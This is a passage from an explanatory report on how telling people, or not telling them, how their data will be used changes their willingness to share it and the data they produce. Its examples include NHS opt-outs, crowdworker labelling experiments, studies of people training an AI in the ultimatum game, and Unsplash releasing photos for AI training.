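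Many people don't know whether they have opted out, which makes it hard to learn their reasons by asking them. Understanding Patient Data's survey summary, *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, reports that 41% of respondents who were comfortable with the use of their data said they had opted out. That is several times the national rate, so most of those who said so were probably mistaken. The summary also reports that 64% of people who said they had opted out were confident in the NHS's data protections, compared with 52% on average. Since many of these people may not have opted out, the figures don't reliably show that distrust was not the reason for opting out.

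Public deliberations, in which participants learn about a policy and discuss it at length, avoid some of this confusion. NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) describes a deliberation about the opt-outs, held as part of a programme meant to build trust in how the NHS uses data. medConfidential dismisses parts of the government's public engagement as little more than "push polls", which steer people towards an answer. Even a fair deliberation, which would show what people want once they understand the system, would not explain why others opted out without understanding it.

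About 20% of people believe they have opted out, according to medConfidential, but only about a quarter of them can be right. Research organisations such as UK Biobank are planning a campaign to explain how the NHS uses health data, hoping that fewer people will opt out. medConfidential expects the campaign to increase opt-outs, because people who learn that they have no opt-out registered may decide to register one.

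## Crowdworkers and what they are told about their task

AI models learn from examples that people have labelled, for instance by marking the bicycles in thousands of photos, deciding which online comments are hateful, or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Developers often hire crowdworkers for this through sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Eckman and colleagues compare labelling to filling in an online survey, because both involve reading a prompt and picking an answer. Unlike survey respondents, who finish when the questions run out, labellers often continue until they choose to stop.

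Crowdworkers know that they are supplying data, unlike patients whose records end up in a database. But clients often don't tell them who they are working for, what the labels are for, or why their work was rejected. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) describes contact between workers and employers on MTurk as almost non-existent. Workers finish most tasks without exchanging a message with the employer, who knows them only by a number.

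Many workers might object to the purpose hidden from them. In 2019 The Intercept reported that Google had used crowdworkers to label images for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The workers apparently did not know they were helping the military. If so, they could not have put in less effort because of it, and Google may even have got more labels by keeping the purpose secret, since some workers would probably have refused the task had they known.

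Clients have good reasons to keep some things secret. As Eckman and colleagues describe, clients may include items whose correct label they already know, to catch workers who misunderstand the task. This works best if workers can't tell which items are tests. Rejecting work without giving a reason is harder to justify, because the worker can't learn from the rejection. When survey researchers asked people who were answering too fast to slow down, those people did so without quitting early.

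### One task, three descriptions

Chandler and Kapelner tested how much knowing the purpose of a task affects workers. They hired 2,471 MTurk workers in the United States and India to find cells in medical images, without telling them that this was an experiment. Workers had to click as close as possible to the centre of each of the 90 cells in an image, which took about five minutes. They earned 10 cents for the first image and one cent less for each image after that, down to a minimum of 2 cents. Before starting, they had to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz, both unpaid.

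Chandler and Kapelner randomly gave each worker one of three descriptions:

- **Cancer research.** The video thanked the workers and explained that researchers had more images than they could label and needed ordinary people to help them find tumour cells.
- **No purpose.** The video gave only the instructions and called the cells "objects of interest".
- **Discarded labels.** Workers got the same bare instructions and a warning that nobody would record their labels. They could leave at that point, and those who stayed had to acknowledge the warning again in the quiz.

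| | Cancer research | No purpose | Discarded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Completed five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average images, among those who completed any | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

The cancer story raised the share of workers who completed at least one image by 4.6 percentage points, after adjusting for their country. The warning about discarded labels lowered it by 4.0 points, but this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

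The cancer story also increased the quantity of work. The share of workers who completed five or more images rose by 8.5 percentage points, or 23%. The average number of images is harder to compare, because the descriptions also affected who started. Including workers who labelled nothing, the average was about 5.7 images with the cancer story, 4.7 with no stated purpose and 4.3 with the warning. The warning had no statistically significant effect on quantity.

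The cancer story made no clear difference to accuracy, but the warning lowered the share of cells that workers marked within two pixels of the centre by 7.2 points. The gap in the table is only 3.7 points because the table gives each worker equal weight, while the 7.2 figure gives each image equal weight and so counts people who labelled many images more heavily. The warning therefore seems to have reduced accuracy most among the most active workers. The true effect may be larger, since Chandler and Kapelner presume that the people who left after the warning would have done worse work than those who stayed.

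Hourly earnings were lowest in the cancer group. Chandler and Kapelner take this as a sign that people will work for less when a task seems meaningful. But pay per image fell as workers went on, so anyone who labelled more would tend to earn less per hour. The differences in earnings were also not statistically significant.

### Harmless guesses and a false story

This experiment comes closest to testing secrecy when it compares workers who were told the cancer story with workers who were told no purpose. The workers who were told no purpose did less work, but they showed no sign of suspicion. One of them assumed that the "objects" were cells and found that quite interesting. Another suggested that crowdworkers could help doctors by doing similar work with medical images. These workers seem to have guessed that the purpose was harmless.

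Workers' ratings at the end also suggest that they were less inspired rather than distrustful. On a five-point scale, workers given the cancer story rated the task's meaningfulness at 4.37, compared with 3.54 for those given no purpose. Workers given the warning rated it almost the same as those given no purpose, at 3.44, although only people who had finished the task could answer.

Distrust also doesn't explain why the warning made people less accurate, because the employer had been open with these workers about what would happen to their labels. Chandler and Kapelner point out that workers have no reason to click carefully if they know that nobody will check.

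The cancer story informed workers about their task, but it also included thanks and a purpose that hardly anyone would object to. To isolate the effect of openness, Chandler and Kapelner would have needed one group that was thanked but not told the purpose, and another that was told an unpopular purpose. Workers told that their labels would help to analyse drone footage, for example, might have done less than workers told nothing.

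The cancer story was not true in any useful sense. Chandler and Kapelner were studying the workers, and they could measure accuracy because they already knew where the cells were in the ten doctored images. So the workers who supplied the most data also had the most false information about it. A client who only wants more labels could do as well with an invented story as with a true one, as long as nobody finds out.

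### Teaching an AI to play fair

A task such as clicking on the centre of a cell has a right answer, so workers who know its purpose can try harder but have no reason to click somewhere else. Many other labelling tasks require a judgement, such as which of two answers is more helpful, and workers may judge differently if they know how the client will use their labels.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a way to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the proposer offers $2 out of $10 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $8 and the responder gets $2. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

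The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a site where people take part in paid studies, and analysed the choices of 213 of them. Each played 24 rounds as the responder, with offers from $1 to $6. Half of the offers supposedly came from another person and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 of the players that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this during the game. The other 103 players heard nothing about training.

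Players who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3, than the other group did, but accepted fair offers just as often. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

These players may have hoped to get better offers in the later session, since an AI that learns people accept $2 can keep offering $2. So in a second experiment, with more than 330 players, the researchers told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group that expected to face the AI itself.

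The table shows how much less often each group accepted offers than players who heard nothing about training. The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much individual players vary, and were calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes.

| Who would face the AI | Unfair offers ($1 to $3) | Fair offers ($4 to $6) |
|---|---|---|
| The player (first experiment) | 0.36 | No significant difference |
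| The player (second experiment) | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Other people (second experiment) | 0.69 | 0.29 |

By the usual conventions, the effects are small to medium for fair offers and mostly medium for unfair ones. Their exact size is uncertain, since the same instructions produced an effect of 0.36 in one experiment and 0.62 in the other. The drop for fair offers in the second experiment seems to come from offers of $4, which still leave the proposer with $6.

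Players gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. They received 5% of what they had won in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. If all six amounts were equally common, someone who rejected every unfair offer lost an average of five cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to do this if more money were at stake, since other research has found that people accept more unfair offers when the sums are larger.

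### A habit that lasted for days

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Again, people who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, says the results were much the same in a version where nobody in the study would ever face the AI.

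The webcam icon might have influenced the players by making them feel watched. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that people still gave up money to make the AI fairer when the researchers removed the icon. The icon is therefore an unlikely cause, although people who know that an AI is learning from their choices may feel watched without it.

The change also outlasted the training. When players came back two or three days later, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session, which lasted only about five minutes, kept playing the same way. The researchers conclude that rejecting unfair offers had become a habit.

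Because this habit persists, asking the same people again a few days later won't tell a developer how they behave when they are not training an AI. They may still be acting as if they were training one. Nobody knows how long the habit lasts or whether people carry it over to other tasks.

### Was it a strategy?

The players who thought they were training an AI answered strategically. The researchers randomly decided who would hear about the training, so we can attribute the difference in rejections to what people heard. Because the researchers also knew how people played without this information, they could measure false or altered answers, which were hard to count in most of the earlier cases in this report.

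But the players may not have calculated much. The researchers did not ask them about their motives, and Kool suggested that the experiment might just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They could just be taking the easy way out," he said.

A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this view. Players trained an AI that would respond to proposals instead of making them, and some would make proposals to this AI themselves in a later session. This reverses the incentive. A player who teaches the AI to accept $2 out of $10 can later offer it $2 and keep $8, so accepting low offers would earn her more money both now and later. Players still rejected unfair offers. The researchers take this as a sign that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

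In the 2023 experiments, the researchers told players only that the AI would learn from their choices, so players also had to guess what it would learn. It could have learned to make fair offers, to keep as much money as possible or to leave the players with as little as possible. Treiman and colleagues expect people would reject even more offers if they knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own winnings. Giving players more detailed information could therefore move their choices further from normal behaviour.

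### Disclosure without distrust

These experiments fit poorly with the claim that secrecy makes data worse. Participants who were told about the AI training changed their answers, while those who were not told behaved normally. There is no sign that the informed participants distrusted the researchers. They seem to have wanted the AI to treat people fairly.

Some crowdworkers may have feared that an AI trained on generous responders would exploit people, which is similar to distrust. But they would not have feared this if the researchers had not mentioned the training.

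The experiments do not show that secrecy is harmless, because the players who were told nothing had no reason to suspect anything. If they had read in the news that game sites were secretly training AI on their choices, they might have rejected unfair offers for the same reason as the informed group, or played carelessly out of annoyance. To test this, a researcher would need a third group that suspects its choices are training an AI but can't find out.

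People who know that an AI is learning from them don't always try to improve it. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations with users. Some users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft had to close the account within 16 hours. This was closer to sabotage than to the players' lessons in fairness, but both groups changed their behaviour because they knew an AI was learning from them.

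Whether the changed answers are worse depends on what the developer wants the AI to learn. If it is supposed to predict which offers people accept in ordinary life, the informed players gave misleading data. If it is supposed to learn what people consider fair, their answers may be better than those of uninformed players. Treiman gave the example of people who drive especially carefully because they are training a self-driving car. In a city like St. Louis, where many drivers speed through yellow lights, a car that has learned only from perfect drivers might be more dangerous.

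### Most people didn't read the details

In the earlier experiments, players could hardly overlook that they were training an AI. Online services usually put this information in a notice that users can skip. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) made the game more like these services by varying whether players could choose to take part in AI training and whether they could read about how their choices would train an AI for future participants.

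Most players opted in, and most did not read the information. Their willingness fits the scenario study in *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, where Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg found that model training did not reduce people's willingness to take part in research. The players who opted in without reading the information behaved much like those who did not know about the training. Only those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

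A second experiment compared brief and detailed notices, and the length does not seem to have mattered much. People spent about the same time reading either version, and their behaviour changed by similar amounts. Eckman and colleagues cite research that survey respondents similarly tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they think they already understand the question.

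Treiman and colleagues conclude that information about AI training changes the data only when people engage with it. But players chose whether to read the information, and people who care about fairness may be both more curious about the training and more likely to reject a low offer. Suppose uninformed players reject 50% of unfair offers overall, and the 20% of people who would choose to read reject 70% even without reading. The other 80% then reject 45%, because 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45 = 50. Readers would reject unfair offers far more often than everyone else even though reading had no effect, and a small experiment could easily miss the five-point gap between non-readers and uninformed players.

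The earlier experiments make it less likely that this is the whole explanation, because the researchers randomly chose who would learn about the training, and the information changed people's choices. Both explanations may be partly right. To separate them, a researcher could require a random half of the players to read the notice and compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other.

Either way, the dataset mixes the choices of people who know what they are teaching with those of people who don't, and the share of players who read the notice can determine what the AI learns. Suppose an AI can offer either $3 or $5 out of $10 and tries to keep as much money as possible on average. Everyone accepts $5, so that offer leaves it with $5. Players who haven't read the notice accept $3 offers 75% of the time, so an AI trained only on their choices will offer $3 and keep an average of $5.25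 (0.75 × $7). Players who have read it accept only 60% of $3 offers, which lowers that average to $4.20, so an AI trained only on their choices will offer $5.

| Share of players who read the notice | Average acceptance of $3 | AI's average earnings from offering $3 | Offer the AI learns to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | $5.25 | $3 |
| 20% | 72% | $5.04 | $3 |
| 25% | 71.25% | $4.99 | $5 |
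| All | 60% | $4.20 | $5 |

These figures are invented, but they show how a small change in the number of people who have read the notice can reverse the result. If 20% have read it, they give up money and the AI still makes unfair offers. If 25% have read it, the AI makes fair offers to everyone. A developer who doesn't record who has read the notice could mistake the reversal for a change in what people want.

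### Honest consent and undisturbed data

A developer who wants users to behave normally could write a notice that few people read. Most users would probably opt in and go on as before, but the data would be unaffected only because they knew little about what they had agreed to. Shortening the notice might not solve this, since people in the second experiment of 2026 spent about as long on the brief version as on the detailed one.

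The developer could also ask for permission afterwards. People would answer normally because they would not yet know about the training, and the developer could delete the data of anyone who refused. But nobody could refuse before the developer collected the data. If people who object also tend to answer differently, deleting their data would cause non-response bias. And once users had learned about the practice, this approach would no longer work for their later answers.

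The developer could also tell everyone in advance that some of their answers will train an AI, without saying which. Workers already accept something similar when a client hides test items among real ones. People would know enough to refuse, but they couldn't limit their efforts to teach the AI to the answers used for training. But they might treat every answer as training, and the habit that Treiman and colleagues observed makes this more likely. None of these experiments tested this arrangement.

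The conflict is much smaller for tasks with a right answer. Chandler and Kapelner's workers were no less accurate when they believed they were helping cancer researchers, and a client can check factual labels by including items with known answers. A client that is open about an unpopular purpose may still lose some workers. The problem is harder for judgements about fairness, offensiveness or helpfulness, because the client has no independent answer to show whether people have changed theirs.

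When people answer differently because they know their answers will train an AI, a developer can at least measure the difference without deceiving anyone. It can give the same task to a separate group whose answers will never be used for training, and compare their answers with those of people who have agreed to training. But if the developer then adjusts the training data to match the separate group's answers, those answers help train the AI, and the group should have been told.

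## Experiments that vary only what people are told about their data

The crowdworkers who were told nothing about AI training had no reason to suspect it, but users of a real service may notice that the company has left something out and wonder why. In 1981 two economists worked out what a perfectly logical person would conclude from that kind of omission. More recent experiments have tested how people react when researchers change what they tell them about their data but not how the data is used.

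### Why silence can be bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may keep quiet about the number in a box but may not lie. If he labels a box "at least six", buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that fits what the seller has told them, so any seller with apples does best to give the number. Economists call this unravelling, because sellers disclose one after another, starting with those who have the fullest boxes.

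The same reasoning applies to people who collect data. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of photo site. Members who knew which kind they were using would upload 90 pictures to a site that shares them with nobody, 60 to one that passes them to a few partners, and 30 to one that sells them to anyone. Members who can't tell upload the average for all the kinds their site could be.

| Sites that are still silent | Uploads to a silent site | Site that gains by speaking |
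|---|---|---|
| Private, sharing and selling | 60 | Private (90 instead of 60) |
| Sharing and selling | 45 | Sharing (60 instead of 45) |
| Selling | 30 | None |

In the end only the selling site stays silent, so members can infer that it sells. But the average site receives 60 pictures whether all three sites are silent or members know everything. When sites are open, members give fewer pictures to the selling site and more to the private one, but the total doesn't change. So a collector has a selfish reason to be open only if its practices are better than people would otherwise assume.

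Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general result for a salesman who can report or conceal facts but cannot misstate them. To apply the proof to sites and their members, let v be what a site would receive if members knew everything, and e what it receives after making whatever statement suits it best. Every site can tell everything, so e is never less than v. But if members' expectations are right on average, the average of e equals the average of v. Both can hold only if e equals v for every site, so no site gains by hiding anything. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

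Since secrecy about data practices is common, some of the assumptions must be wrong in practice, including the assumption that a site loses nothing by disclosing its practices. Suppose a site that explains its practices loses the equivalent of 20 pictures, because it has to pay lawyers or reveal its plans to competitors. The private site still does better by explaining them, and ends up with 70. The sharing site would end up with 40, so it prefers to stay silent and receive 45. The selling site now also receives 45, instead of 30, because people can no longer tell from its silence that it sells data.

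Another assumption is that people notice the silence. If half the members never notice and keep uploading 60 pictures, the average for a selling site that stays silent is again 45. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a simple game. Players who held private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Contributors seldom get such feedback, since they rarely find out where their data went. Milgrom also shows that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman can report the most favourable ones and leave out the rest.

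People must also be able to check what they are told. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor. A promise to "take your privacy seriously" is closer to the doctor's claim, because a site that sells its members' data can make it too. Grossman argues that a guarantee can replace a statement when buyers can't check quality, as when a car maker promises to pay for breakdowns. A photo site could promise to compensate members for leaks, but a victim might struggle to prove which company had leaked the data.

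Finally, people must know that the collector has something to disclose. A new company that hasn't decided what to do with its data looks the same to outsiders as one that is hiding its plans.

### A known chance and a vague one

Contributors who suspect that sharing their data could harm them usually can't quantify the chance of harm. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by comparing risk, where people know the chance of harm, with ambiguity, where they don't.

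Researchers recruited 610 people from a crowdwork site, collected personal details from them, and sent them to a simulated online shop. A standard basket of products earned 20 coins, worth 40 cents. A basket personalised by an AI earned 35 coins, but to get it people had to submit three items of personal data. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would use it to charge them 30 coins more in the next stage.

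The data that could leak were sensitive for some participants (gender, age and income range) and preferences for others, such as their patience and willingness to take risks. A neutral group also gave their gender, age and income range, but these data could not leak. Instead, a lottery decided whether they would pay the extra 30 coins for having used the AI. Because the neutral group shared the same data as the sensitive-data group and could lose the same amount of money, any difference between the two groups must come from the idea of a leak.

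Half of the participants learned that the chance of a leak, or of losing the lottery, was 30%. The others learned only that it was between 10% and 50%. The table shows how many chose the AI.

| | Chance stated as 30% | Chance between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral lottery | About 50% | 56% |
| Leak of preference data | About 50% | 42% |
| Leak of sensitive data | About 50% | 34% |

When people knew the probability of a leak, the threat of one made no difference to the share who chose the AI. When they knew only the range of possible probabilities, the threat lowered that share by 14 percentage points for preference data and 22 points for sensitive data. The 14-point drop is barely statistically significant, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

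Comparing the table's columns is more useful for the question of secrecy, because the threatened use of the data is the same across them. Replacing the exact figure with a range lowered the sharing of sensitive data by about 16 points and of preference data by about 8. Each cell of the table had only about 100 people, so a fall of 8 points could easily be chance. The evidence that vagueness deters people from sharing is reasonable for sensitive data and weak for preferences.

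A general dislike of unknown odds does not explain the results. The neutral group faced the same unknown odds and, if anything, chose the AI more often. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who hear a range expect something near the worst end of it. Let p be the chance of a leak that a person expects, and c the number of coins she would give up to avoid the threat of one, apart from the money she might lose. She does better with the AI on average if

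35 − 30p − c > 20, or c < 15 − 30p

At a 30% chance, only someone who would give up at least 6 coins (12 cents) to avoid a leak should refuse. At 50%, anyone who dislikes leaks at all should refuse.

This explanation is incomplete. About half of the neutral group refused the AI at a 30% chance, although accepting it paid 6 coins more on average, so these people apparently disliked risk. If a range had made them expect a 50% chance of losing the lottery, even more should have refused, but they didn't. Participants may have been pessimistic about leaks but not about lotteries. That would be close to distrust, because it would mean they expected worse from whoever held their data than from a random draw.

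This reading fits the answers to a questionnaire at the end, where people in the leak conditions reported feeling much more betrayed by a leak than the neutral group did by losing the lottery. But this feeling was just as strong when they had known the chance of a leak, so betrayal alone doesn't explain why only the vague threat changed their choices. The threat of a leak also didn't make people punish the seller's algorithm by bargaining harder.

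### Paying for certainty

Erlei and colleagues also asked what people would pay to avoid leaks. Participants could bid up to 30 coins for a "privacy label" that ruled out leaks in a second round on a new platform. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what the label is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they buy it but not the price they pay.

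The label was worth at most 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets. People who had refused the AI should have bid 15, since the label would let them switch safely to the better basket. People who had used the AI should have bid less, because they had already accepted the danger. Instead, AI users bid more, with an average of 17.7 coins compared with 13.6 for the others.

Erlei and colleagues see this as strong demand for certainty and for institutions that certify how companies handle data. But it is weak evidence about privacy, because the neutral group bid about as much to avoid its lottery. The average bid was also close to 15, the middle of the scale, where many people would end up if the bidding rule confused them. Participants showed more clearly that leaks bother them when they learned that one had happened and could revise their bids. They raised their bids by 3.65 coins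 for preference data and 2.86 for sensitive data, while people who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs.

In the second round, people whose data had leaked were much more likely to use the AI than people whose data had not. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may become resigned to leaks or used to them. A simpler explanation is that the people whose data leaked had been willing to share from the start, since only those who chose the AI in the first round could suffer a leak. The analysis accounted for the kind of data and the label, but not for this earlier choice.

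The experiment was about leaks, and no participant decided whether an AI could learn from their data. A company trains an AI on purpose, whereas a leak is an accident that the company also wants to avoid. The participants also knew that a leak could happen and roughly how likely it was, so the range of 10% to 50% is more like a vague privacy notice than like silence. A precise figure encourages people to share only if it is low enough. With a stated chance of 60%, the AI basket would have earned 17 coins on average, less than the standard one.

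### When uncertainty makes people less careful

Earlier research pointed the other way. Erlei and colleagues cite work by Acquisti and Grossklags, who found that people valued their personal information less when they were uncertain who would receive it and why. They also cite an online experiment by Sachs and Schnurr, in which people preferred not to know how likely a privacy violation was when it would cost them something.

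These results are compatible with the leak experiment if uncertainty sometimes keeps people from thinking of the harm. Someone may want $5 to disclose her weight if the form doesn't mention any recipients, and $50 if it lists her insurer. Participants in the leak experiment could not overlook the danger, because they had to answer four questions about the rules correctly before they began. Vagueness may therefore deter people who already have a particular harm in mind and reassure people who don't.

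Any collector who hopes to win trust by publishing exact figures has a problem, because people who would rather not know the odds can skip the notice. Most players in the fairness game skipped the information about AI training when reading it was optional.

### Promises that arouse suspicion

A promise of confidentiality can make people wary. In German experiments by Eleanor Singer, an American survey researcher, and colleagues, people assumed there was a particular reason for mentioning confidentiality. Respondents who read an elaborate promise expected more sensitive questions and were less willing to take part.

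Respondents learn from a promise of confidentiality that the researchers will protect their answers, but they also infer that the answers may need protecting. Suppose a respondent expects a 10% chance of an embarrassing question and a 20% chance that her answer would get out. The chance of embarrassment is then 2% (0.10 × 0.20). After reading a page about encryption and locked cabinets, she thinks only 5% of answers get out, but she now expects a 50% chance of an embarrassing question. The chance of embarrassment rises to 2.5% (0.50 × 0.05), so she is more worried than before even though she believes the assurances.

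If a survey is openly about drug use, the respondent already knows that the questions are sensitive, so a promise of confidentiality can only reassure her. This fits a 1995 review of confidentiality experiments by Singer and two colleagues, which found that promises slightly improved response when the topic was sensitive and made no clear difference otherwise.

The unravelling argument doesn't account for this effect. In Grossman's example, buyers already know that the boxes contain apples and are unsure only how many. Many contributors have never thought about what a collector might do with their data, so a reassurance may be what first makes them aware of the danger.

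### Swiss voters and an open-source chatbot

In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming votes on Swiss ballot initiatives. It ran on Apertus, an open-source language model from two Swiss universities. After asking the chatbot at least two questions, participants in Switzerland decided whether to donate their anonymised conversation as training data to improve the model.

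All participants read a short description of how the researchers would use the data. Some also saw a "Data Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels, listing who had made the model, where its data came from and how it protected privacy. Some got a control panel to choose how much of the conversation to share, for what purposes, where to store it and for how long.

| | Participants | Donated |
|---|---|---|
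| Short description only | 50 | 90.0% |
| With label | 53 | 90.6% |
| With control panel | 45 | 93.3% |
| With both | 57 | 93.0% |

Overall, 188 of the 205 participants donated, or 91.7%. Neither the label nor the control panel made a significant difference.

The donation rate was already 90%, which left little room for improvement (a ceiling effect). Wildemann and Ambach had chosen the sample size to detect a doubling of the odds of donating. Doubling the odds would raise a rate of 50% to 67%, which is easy to detect, but would raise a rate of 90% only to 95%. With about 100 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment would usually have missed an increase that small.

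Wildemann and Ambach also ran a Bayesian analysis and concluded that the treatments had no effect. But the analysis compared "no difference" with an alternative in which the donation rates could be anything from 0% to 100%. It therefore provides strong evidence against a large difference but little evidence about a difference of a few percentage points.

The donation rate had little room to rise, but it could have fallen. If reading about the model had frightened many people, the rate would have dropped visibly, and it didn't. This is still limited evidence about openness, because the label did not make people feel better informed. They rated how informed they felt at 4.83 on a six-point scale with the label and 4.67 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Apparently the short description had already told them as much as they wanted to know.

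People had reasons to trust this collector. The project was academic and non-commercial, kept its data in Switzerland and promised to help democracy. About half of the participants came through LinkedIn, university networks and the researchers' personal contacts. When asked what had mattered most, participants often mentioned improving the AI, supporting democracy or helping research, and one in six of those who answered said that the data weren't personal. Refusing may also have been awkward. Counting the other 79 people, who did not finish the survey, as refusals would put the donation rate at about 66%. The donation was also simulated, and the researchers stored no conversations, but participants learned this only at the end.

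### What people did with the controls

The control panel made people feel more in control, and most of the 102 people who had it used it to set limits. About 68% allowed only academic research, 69% wanted the data stored in Switzerland or the European Union, and 60% wanted the researchers to delete the data once it had served its purpose. Yet 74% were willing to share the full conversation.

Wildemann and Ambach conclude that control affected the terms on which people donated, not whether they donated. People could set limits without giving anything up, and they had to answer all four questions before they could donate, so even someone with mild preferences would have recorded them. People without the panel donated almost as often, so the limits are not evidence that those who set them would otherwise have refused.

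A company that had to respect the limits, though, could use only about a third of the conversations commercially, despite the high donation rate. A yes-or-no question would have hidden this, since many people who said yes would have preferred a narrower use.

The panel may also have made people think about what could go wrong. On the six-point scale, perceived risk was 2.73 among those who saw only the short description and 3.41 among those who also saw the panel. By a rough calculation, this gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but it is the largest of several possible differences, so it could still be due to chance. If the effect is real, it resembles the reaction to elaborate confidentiality promises, except that here people donated anyway.

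### Being informed and being asked

The scenario study by Alzughbi and colleagues separates telling people about a later use of their data from letting them refuse it. Each of 157 Americans read 12 descriptions of studies in which they would talk to a language model, and said whether they would take part. The researchers varied seven features of the descriptions, including the topic, how long the data would be stored and what would happen if someone wanted to reuse it. On average, people said they would take part in 61% of the studies.

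Participants were less willing when they were told that nobody would ask for their consent again than when they were promised information about further uses. Adding a right to opt out, or a promise to use the data only if they opted in, made no significant difference compared with the promise of information alone. So people wanted to know about later uses but on average did not insist on being able to refuse them.

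How consent was handled affected people's willingness to share data only when the researchers would keep the data indefinitely, and it mattered little when the data were fully anonymous. Anonymity had by far the largest effect of any feature. People have less to fear from undisclosed uses of a conversation when their names are no longer attached to it.

The wording of the descriptions may partly explain why model training did not put people off. In the descriptions without training, people read that the data would not improve the AI "but" could be re-used for other purposes. That may have sounded more suspicious than the alternative, which at least gave them one purpose they could understand. The decisions were also hypothetical. Because every description covered all seven features, the study only shows how people react to practices they know about, and cannot show what happens when a researcher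 does not mention them.

### What people assumed beforehand

Whether information makes people more or less willing to share data depends largely on what they believed before they got it. Suppose, for example, that three people in the leak experiment each have a dislike of leaks worth 3 coins. By the formula above, they should share their data if they think the chance of a leak is below 40%.

| Chance she assumed | Chance she learns | Before | After |
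|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 30% | Refuses | Shares |
| 10% | 30% | Shares | Shares |
| 10% | 45% | Shares | Refuses |

Information makes people more willing to share their data when they had feared something worse than the truth, as participants in the leak experiment may have done when they heard only a range. It makes them less willing when the truth is worse than they had assumed, or when it draws their attention to a danger they hadn't considered. This may be why more people say they would opt out of sharing their NHS records after hearing how the system works. Information has no effect when people have already made up their minds, as most of the Swiss participants apparently had.

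The same announcement can have all these effects at once. Suppose 1,000 people use a service and 500 of them share their data. The company then publishes a leak risk of 42%. Of the people sharing, 100 had assumed a lower risk and now stop, while 100 others who had assumed a higher risk now start. The company still has data from 500 people and may conclude that nobody cared about the announcement. But a fifth of its contributors are new, and they are less cautious than the people they replaced. If caution is related to what the company is measuring, its results will change.

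## Photographers whose pictures Unsplash released for AI training

In August 2020 the stock-photo site Unsplash announced that anyone could train AI on a set of 25,000 of its members' nature pictures, even for commercial purposes. The photographers could not opt out, and Unsplash did not pay them. This was a real change, whereas participants in the experiments on leaks and chatbot conversations had only a few cents or a simulated donation at stake. Researchers could count how many pictures people uploaded to Unsplash before and after the change.

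Unsplash announced the release, so we can learn more from it about using people's work without consent than about secrecy. Some photographers probably missed the announcement, however. They had already uploaded the pictures in the set, so they could mainly change what they contributed afterwards, like people who had already answered the 1940 census. The photographers did not lose sales on the site, since Unsplash gives pictures away, but image generators trained on their work might later compete with them for paid commissions.

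### How Unsplash chose the pictures

In the 2025 version of *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Christian Peukert of the University of Lausanne and four colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 8,298 Unsplash users whose pictures were in the AI training dataset with 3,754 whose pictures were not.

Unsplash selected the pictures with a database query, and among those that met its criteria, inclusion was close to random. The query could not select for how photographers felt about AI or how much they planned to upload the next year. Had the photographers volunteered, the affected group would have consisted of people who liked AI or cared little about their pictures.

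Even when pictures are selected at random, photographers with more eligible pictures are more likely to be affected, so the affected group will contain more of the active photographers. If each eligible picture has a 60% chance of inclusion, for example, a photographer with one has a 60% chance of being affected and a photographer with four has a 97% chance (1 − 0.4⁴). Before the release, affected users uploaded an average of 2.90 pictures a month, compared with 1.33 for comparison users.

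### Fewer and less varied pictures

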